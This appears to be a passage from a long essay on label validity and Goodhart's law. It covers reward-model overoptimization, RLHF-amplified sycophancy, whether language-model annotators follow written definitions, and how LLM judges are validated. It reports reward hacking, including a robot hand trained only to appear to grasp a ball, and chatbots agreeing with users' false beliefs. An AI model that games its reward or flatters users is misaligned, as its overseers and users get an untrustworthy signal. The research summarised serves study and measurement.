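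Scoring people against the label, as in the recidivism experiments, can also make a good reviewer look bad. Suppose a nurse overrules the cost model on 20 patients and is right about the medical need of 15, but her decisions match the cost records for only six. If an experiment treats cost as the truth, she will appear to have made the decisions worse. The finding that most judges did badly when they overruled an algorithm has the same weakness, although failure to appear in court is a better measure of what judges want to prevent than cost is of illness.

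According to Guerdan and colleagues, no experiment has separated justified doubts about a tool from a general dislike of algorithms. The hospital data would suit such a test. Researchers could show doctors the cost scores with the patients' charts, tell half of the doctors that the score predicts cost, and compare both groups' choices with blood tests withheld from the model and the doctors.

### Four ways to spoil a measure

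So far, nobody has tried to push the score up or down, but Goodhart's law concerns what happens when people do. Its popular form is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which the Nevada graduation score can illustrate.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, a proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing extreme scores also means choosing extreme noise. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, pupils who score two points worse than average on the proxy will on average be only one point worse on the goal.

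An *extremal* failure occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which anyone checked the relationship between the measure and what it stands for. For example, absences might be a good sign of need up to 40 days a year, but most pupils with 150 absences have moved away.

In the causal case, the people in charge act on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal. A state could raise its graduation rate by dropping a required course, but the extra graduates would have learned nothing more.

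*Adversarial.* Other people respond for their own reasons. A district that receives money for each low-scoring pupil has an incentive to record every absence.

A specification error can occur without any of these mechanisms. Cost was a poor measure of illness among Black patients at the hospital even though nobody was trying to raise or lower anyone's score. The regressional variant is the most similar, because the gap between proxy and goal exists from the start and selection concentrates it among the chosen cases. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Goodhart's law as amplifying misspecification.

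*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that the amplification has a limit if the error is small everywhere. Suppose a proxy misjudges every available option by at most ε. The option with the highest proxy score may be overrated by ε, and the best option may be underrated by ε, so choosing the first instead of the second loses at most 2ε in true value, no matter how thorough the search. But developers know the error only on the cases they have tested, and a thorough search tends to find untested ones.

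### When one model defines the truth

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in machine learning are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, which scored pairs of answers and always labelled the higher-scoring one as better. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, optimized a language model against each one, and scored the results with the gold model.

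One of their methods, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. The small model's score kept rising as n grew, but the gold score rose and then fell. It followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original language model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = α / 2β. Gao and colleagues expect β, which causes the fall, to reflect mostly the extremal variant, in which the small model meets answers unlike any it was trained on. With regressional noise alone, they point out, the gold score would never fall.

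In this experiment, the gold model both supplies the labels and defines what counts as a good answer, so Y and Y* are identical and the second term of the bound is zero by design. All the damage comes from fitting the label imperfectly and then optimizing for it too hard, and more data reduced that damage. Gao and colleagues call this setup the main limitation of their work, since real labels can also differ from what people intend. They mention a robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball but learned from human feedback only to look as if it did, because the people labeling its attempts approved ones that looked right.

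Aouad and colleagues kept this design in 2026, with a larger gold model and the added noise. Their results are good evidence about how well more data compensates for random mistakes, but they can't show what happens when the definition behind the labels is wrong.

### Bias in the labels, amplified

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, to people who prefer agreeable answers when they compare pairs of answers. Much of the analysis assumes that the learned reward accurately summarizes those preferences, so any fault in the reward comes from the labels.

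Optimization multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is now the strength of the optimization. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false claim 30 per cent of the time before optimization. Suppose also that all answers agreeing with the claim have the same reward, and all answers correcting it share a different reward. The table shows how often the chatbot agrees after optimization.

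| What the labels favour | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the user, by 1 point | 28% | 14% | 5% |
| Neither | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Agreeing with the user, by 1 point | 32% | 54% | 76% |

Strong optimization pressure on biased labels increases sycophancy. Weak pressure on biased labels has little effect, pressure on neutral labels has none, and pressure on good labels reduces sycophancy. Real rewards vary from answer to answer, and Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make a model more sycophantic even if correcting answers earn higher rewards on average. In their computational experiments, reward gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

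They also propose to remedy this by penalising agreement just enough to keep sycophancy from rising. This requires someone who has already identified the bias and can recognise agreement with a false belief, which is easier when the belief is an arithmetic mistake than when it concerns a contested category.

### The case for blaming the pressure

Many researchers see the label as a smaller problem than heavy optimization. They could argue that nearly every proxy has some error and that most do little harm until someone optimizes them hard. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports this with an analysis showing that a reward model's errors among the highest-scoring answers matter far more than its errors elsewhere. A model with such errors can look acceptable under light optimization and then collapse under heavier optimization. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi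 and Hoang (2024) prove that whether over-optimizing a measure is useless or harmful depends on how often the measure is very far from the goal.

Optimization can also create errors that the original labels did not contain. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that standard training may miss the best result even with unlimited data, because the chatbot's answers drift away from those that people labeled. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the truth on the training cases than rewards learned from clean preferences, but further from it on the cases that arose during optimization. A test on held-back training cases would therefore have favoured the wrong reward. Fresh labels help with this kind of drift, although *Reward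 Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research in which each new round brought a smaller gain.

This argument is strong for chatbots, where a search may go through thousands of candidate answers, but weaker for most of the classifiers discussed so far. A hospital that takes the top 3 per cent of patients is selecting about as hard as someone who picks the best of 33, and its patients don't change their medical histories to score higher. Most of the harm from the cost label existed before any such pressure.

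### An experiment to separate them

To measure the two contributions, researchers would need one gold model to define the construct and score all the final answers, and a second to supply biased labels. The second might score answers as the first does, but with a fixed bonus for agreement. The researchers would train some reward models on the first model's labels and others on the second's, vary the amount of data, and optimize against each reward model both lightly and heavily.

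The effect of the labels is the difference between the results with biased and correct labels under light optimization. The effect of optimization is the difference between the results of strong and light optimization with correct labels. Any remaining change is due to the combination. If the neutral row in the table above stands for the correct labels, switching from neutral labels under light optimization to biased labels under strong optimization raises agreement by 46 points. Biased labels alone account for two of those points, strong optimization alone for none, and the combination for 44. In that case, asking which of the two causes more damage would have no useful answer.

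Two earlier experiments tested the effect of wrong labels. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulation of training from human feedback, flipped 0, 17.5, 25 or 35 per cent of labels and applied best-of-n sampling. Quality fell as n increased only when at least 25 per cent of labels were flipped, and label noise accounted for most of the fall. Gao and colleagues had seen quality fall without any noise, so noise can't be necessary in general. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared clean labels with labels that were 25 per cent wrong. They trained five reward models on the same data and optimized cautiously wherever the five disagreed, which practically eliminated the fall in quality under best-of-n sampling in both conditions.

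Both experiments flipped labels at random, so they tested noise rather than a wrong definition. Coste and colleagues' remedy would probably do much less against a wrong definition, because five models that all learned to reward agreement would give it similarly high scores.

The hospital study trained models on three different labels for the same patients, which is already half of the experiment for a classifier. Researchers could now select the top 1, 3, 10 and 30 per cent of patients with each model and compare the groups by blood pressure and blood sugar readings, which none of the models used as a label.

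## Do language models apply the definition they are given?

The hospital researchers had to build their labels from records that other people had kept. A developer with a language model can write a definition and have the model label thousands of documents by it. If the model follows the written definition, that is the operational definition, and it stays the same for every document. But the model has already learned many uses of words like "terrorism" and "toxic" from its training data, and it may label by those instead.

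### The same texts under rival definitions

Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, 2026) tested whether language models apply the definition they are given, using six concepts that researchers define in competing ways. They took 25 definitions from published datasets and studies, five for protest and four for each of the other concepts. Three models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5) labeled each text INCLUDE, EXCLUDE or INDETERMINATE under every definition of the relevant concept. INDETERMINATE was for texts that lacked a fact the definition required, such as the size of a crowd.

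Protest had 3,249 texts, mostly short event notes and news articles. Assassination and terrorism shared a set of news articles, and the other three concepts had 600 texts each. Definition sensitivity is the share of texts whose label differs between two rival definitions, averaged over all pairs of definitions.

That share means little by itself, because models also change their labels when only the wording changes. Suppose a model labels 100 news reports under a rule that a protest needs at least 50 people, and 30 labels change when the developer switches to a rule that needs only three. If 28 labels also change when the developer rewrites "at least 50" as "no fewer than 50", the 30 changes are hardly evidence that the model followed the new rule. If the rewording changes only four labels, most of the 30 changes probably come from the new rule. Mamaev and colleagues therefore paraphrased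 seven of the definitions twice, keeping their requirements the same. The paraphrase floor is the share of labels that differ between two wordings of one definition.

Each cell below gives definition sensitivity and then the floor, in per cent of texts.

| Concept | Gemma | Qwen | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
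| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
| Fake news | 17.2 / 9.7 | 14.3 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 22.2 |

Sensitivity is 1.8 to 7 times the floor in all 18 cells. The individual cases are also encouraging. In one, about a dozen people protested outside a high school to ask a school board member to resign. All three models included the event under a definition that requires at least three participants and excluded it under one that requires at least 50, citing that minimum as the reason.

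No definition of hate speech led any model to include more than 3.3 per cent of the texts, so changing the definition could change few labels. The low sensitivity for hate speech therefore doesn't show that its definitions are nearly interchangeable. The protest and assassination texts were chosen to include borderline cases, which probably raised the sensitivity figures for those concepts and for terrorism.

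Sonnet's 61 per cent for fake news is an artefact. The texts were single-sentence claims without the facts about the news outlet that some definitions require. Sonnet received them in batches of up to 50 and tended to give every text in a batch the same label. When the researchers ran one batch again with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed.

### Does a changed label mean a correct one?

Mamaev and colleagues take their results as a sign that the models applied the definitions. The results do show that the definitions had an effect, but a label can change and still be wrong, and the study had no correct answers to compare with. (Before labeling, the models had answered nearly all of a set of questions about what the definitions required. A person can also pass a test on a rule and then forget to use it.)

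The best evidence comes from pairs of definitions where one is stricter than the other. In 2024 the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, stopped counting labour strikes and pickets by striking workers. A model that applies the new definition should change labels from INCLUDE to EXCLUDE and rarely the other way. Gemma changed 264 labels from INCLUDE to EXCLUDE and 10 the other way, Qwen 284 and 8, and Sonnet 309 and 14. Yet the share of texts that Sonnet included fell by only 1.7 percentage points, so about 240 more texts must have moved from INDETERMINATE to INCLUDE than the other way. It is not obvious why a stricter definition would have this effect.

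Another pair of definitions differs only in that one requires the assassin to succeed. Any text that meets this stricter definition must also meet the looser one, but models excluded between 4.5 and 9.6 per cent of the texts under the looser definition that they included under the stricter one. These models follow a definition roughly, with noticeable contradictions.

Language models may follow a definition only while it stays close to the familiar meaning of the word. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, proposed a harder test, which swaps the names in a codebook (the written instructions for annotators) so that each name has another category's definition. A model that follows the definitions should still label the texts correctly. Mamaev and colleagues report that when He and colleagues ran such a test in 2026, every method scored below 0.20 on a measure of accuracy that runs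 from 0 to 1. Models seem to follow the name when it conflicts with the definition. Rival definitions of protest don't create this conflict, because they all describe something most people would recognise as a protest.

Halterman and Keith also tested whether models apply exclusions. A model should reject a label only if the codebook contains the exclusion and the document contains the excluded feature. The models they tested did poorly. The newer models in Mamaev's study handled the exclusion of strikes much better, though that test was less demanding. Rewriting a codebook can help. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), one model put 9 of 50 known assassination reports under "other", and another put 14 there. The researchers revised the entry for "other" and then the one for "assassination". Gemma's results moved in the predicted direction after each revision, though these results come from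 the development sample used to make the revisions.

### Intention and instructions

Content moderators have to apply criteria that require more judgement than a crowd's size or a victim's death, which are usually stated in the text. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tests four models on the same texts under three separate criteria: whether the language is offensive on its surface, whether the author intends or endorses harm, and whether the text contains usable instructions for causing harm.

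One user asked a chatbot, "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" The question is unsafe under the intention criterion but safe under the instructions criterion, because it contains no instructions. Llama 3.1 70B marked it unsafe under both.

A model that applies the criterion it is given should get both answers right when two criteria require different ones. Random guessing would achieve this 25 per cent of the time, and a model that ignored the criterion would never achieve it, because its two answers would always match. On a set of real conversations between users and chatbots, the four models got both answers right in 6 to 17 per cent of the cases where intention and instructions conflicted. On the other three datasets, the range was 22 to 53 per cent. The models were often better at separating offensive language from intention. On news comments, for example, GPT-5.2 got both answers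 right in 74 per cent of the cases where those two criteria conflicted, compared with 29 per cent for intention and instructions.

Zhang and colleagues took their reference labels from another model, GPT-4.1, which scored each text on six features without seeing the criteria. Fixed rules then turned the scores into labels. Five people checked 200 of the texts, and their majority judgement matched the labels 82 per cent of the time for surface language, 84 per cent for intention and 98 per cent for instructions. Mistakes in the labels therefore explain some of the failures, but surely not a success rate of 6 per cent. The four models tested are no longer the newest, and Zhang and colleagues accept that more detailed prompts might help. They deliberately used ordinary policy language because platforms write that way.

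### The word "you"

For years, most research on toxic conversations online relied on Perspective, a Google tool that closes at the end of 2026. Language models are likely to replace it. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared seven of them with human raters on news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled 1.25 million of the comments, and its main prompt included the raters' own question and definitions.

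All seven models tested flagged comments containing "you" as toxic too often. Haiku, for example, labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when the researchers changed "you" to "they". Among comments that the human majority considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12 per cent of those without "you" or a related word and 51 per cent of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6 and 10 per cent.

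This fault matters because replies usually address the person they answer. The share of non-toxic comments containing "you" rises from 23 per cent at the start of a thread to 61 per cent six or more replies down, so Haiku flagged more comments deeper in the conversation. Between the first comment and the fifth level of replies, toxicity rises by 4.7 percentage points according to Haiku's labels but falls by 0.6 points according to the human labels. A researcher using Haiku instead of human raters would therefore conclude that arguments escalate.

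To check the cause, Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person throughout a sample of 60,668 comments, which removed two thirds of the false rise. Among comments that no human rater had marked as toxic or insulting, Haiku's rate still climbed from 8 to 43 per cent as the number of second-person words grew, which makes it less likely that the raters had missed some subtle rudeness. But the pronoun doesn't explain the whole rise. When Haiku also saw the comment being answered, rewriting both comments removed only a quarter of it.

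Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic did not help either. The false rise in toxicity grew from 1.24 to about 1.5 percentage points per level of replies. The choice of model mattered more. When Gemma was set to flag as many comments as the raters did, its labels showed a slight fall in toxicity, as the raters' labels had. Haiku also reversed the order of 16 of the 74 pairs of news sites that clearly differed in their share of toxic comments.

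Developers usually validate a model by measuring how well it agrees with people overall. Yue and Vance prove that high overall agreement does not guarantee a correct conclusion about where toxicity occurs. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On these data, a model with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many comments as the raters could produce any result from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65, depending on which few comments it mislabels.

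The proposed remedy is to buy human labels for the comments that most affect the conclusion and use them to correct the model's estimate. In simulations, about a thousand labels were enough to rule out the rise estimated with Haiku. That seems a modest price, though the corrected estimate still depends on what the raters consider toxic.

### People revise the definition as they go

So far we have assumed that the developer knows the definition before the model starts. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine people use a tool that helps them write criteria for judging a language model's output. Most had the model pick out names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants' criteria changed as they graded the results, a change the researchers call criteria drift.

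Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, while others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two started with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, and failed any output that broke it. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of them twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

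The participants in Shankar and colleagues' study knew they were changing the rule, which makes criteria drift different from the drift in human judgement that makes purple dots look blue. Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

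Later studies mostly found that people made their criteria longer and more precise. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), one participant added a patient's age to a criterion about blood loss after noticing that losing blood is more dangerous for children. Participants seldom deleted anything at that stage. Users in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) often made criteria more specific, though some broadened them to cover more cultural practices. In *iRULER* (2026), applying a scoring guide to real writing helped people find logical flaws in the guide.

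*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether people make these apparent improvements because they are discovering what they meant or just reacting to the outputs in front of them. The proper-noun rule shows why this is hard to answer. Participants may have realised that "every" was too strict, or they may have lowered the standard to what the model could manage. Someone could test this by giving two groups different outputs to grade and comparing the criteria they end up with. If the criteria differed a lot, the outputs would be shaping the definition.

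A model can at least apply the final wording to every case again, which would be expensive with human annotators.

### Choosing a judge when two answers are reasonable

Companies also use language models to rate the output of other models, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. To choose a judge, they usually have people rate some examples, take the majority answer as correct and pick the model that matches it most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong when a single rater thinks more than one rating is reasonable.

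Suppose 100 people read a comment. Thirty think only "toxic" is right, 40 think only "not toxic" is right, and 30 think either would be reasonable. When they have to choose one, the last 30 all choose "not toxic", so "toxic" gets 30 votes. We then run two judges 100 times each. Judge A's responses have the same 30/40/30 split as the people's views, but it chooses "toxic" when either label is reasonable, so it outputs "toxic" 60 times. Judge B never accepts both labels as reasonable, and it outputs "toxic" 30 times.

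Judge B matches the human votes perfectly, so the usual method selects it. But 60 of the 100 people would accept "toxic" as a reasonable label, and only Judge A reflects this. A platform that wants to remove anything most people could reasonably call toxic needs Judge A.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that when raters must pick a single answer, researchers cannot tell which answers the raters found reasonable unless the task includes an option for every combination of reasonable answers. Here, it would be enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. Alternatively, raters can mark every answer they consider reasonable, and whoever uses the judge can decide what to do with the doubtful cases.

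The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models used as judges. Judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31 per cent worse than those chosen from people's full sets of answers. In an earlier version with eight models, the best judge of toxicity ranked second to last under the usual method.

The same issue arises with Mamaev's INDETERMINATE label, which Gemma gave to 63 per cent of texts under one definition of protest. A developer who needs a yes or no for each text has to decide whether to count these as protest, without guidance from the definition.

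### What "harmful" means in a safety test

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests and then test whether they do, often using another model as the judge. The judges' instructions define "harmful" differently. According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), some count any unsafe content as harmful, while others also consider whether the answer is relevant and useful. If someone asks for a bomb recipe and the chatbot produces a violent but useless rant, the answer may count as harmful under the first definition but not the second.

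A company's policy can also supply the definition. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) defined "harmful" as violating OpenAI's usage policy, and used OpenAI's moderation tool to pick 1,357 harmful texts from 2,500 candidates. Two annotators read 400 of these and, after discussion, agreed that all 400 were harmful. This is good evidence that the tool rarely flagged harmless texts, but it can't show how many harmful texts the tool missed, because the annotators read none of the other 1,143.

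In a separate check of 600 chatbot responses, Perspective and the first version of Meta's Llama Guard were less than 73 per cent accurate, while two later versions of Llama Guard reached about 80 per cent. Chu and colleagues link these results to the study's use of OpenAI's policies. A detector built for another policy can score lower because it applies its own definition correctly.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested whether a developer can get a judge to apply a different definition of safety by giving it one. The researchers tried leaving the definition out, changing it so that self-harm information was always minor and sexual content always serious, and replacing it with an absurd one about ball sports. The paper describes the judges' prior notions of safety as rigid. This rigidity helps prevent a prompt from getting anything approved by redefining "safe", but it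 is a problem for a hospital or an adult website that has good reasons for a different rule.

Judges can also respond to things that have little to do with harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) cites research in which apologetic or wordy phrasing affected their safety ratings. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), two judges agreed at rates of 0.75 and 0.81 on two safety tests of small language models, and their disagreements made the models' rankings unstable. Ambiguous labels were especially common for badly written or unclear answers. A model could therefore get a middling safety label partly because it writes poorly.

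### One reader or many

Language models have the advantage of consistency. When Yue and Vance had Haiku label a sample again, 2.4 per cent of its flags changed. The two researchers who judged uses of "rather than" changed 16 and 24 per cent of their repeated labels. Their task was different and perhaps harder, but few human annotators could match Haiku's consistency.

Consistent mistakes don't cancel out. If five annotators each wrongly and independently flag 10 per cent of harmless comments, a majority vote wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent. Running one model five times doesn't help if it flags the same 10 per cent every time. Human mistakes are never fully independent, but Yue and Vance found that they are much less tied to the structure of a conversation than Haiku's. About 65 per cent of a single rater's effect on the trend in toxicity came from errors unrelated to a comment's place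 in the thread, compared with 6 per cent of Haiku's.

When a category is contested, labeling with a single model also loses the disagreements between groups of annotators. If every platform used the same model, its interpretation would replace those of the annotators everywhere, and the high consistency of the labels would make this harder to notice. People also bring their own notions to a definition. None of these studies gave human annotators the same swaps and paraphrases, so we don't yet know whether people follow a written definition more closely than models do.

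Models seem most useful for comparing definitions, such as those of extremism from 2011 and 2024. A developer could paraphrase each definition to measure how often labels change because of wording alone. People could then review the cases whose labels change between definitions, along with a random sample of the rest. The developer should also let the model answer INDETERMINATE when records don't reveal a person's motive, as with Tom, the podcaster.
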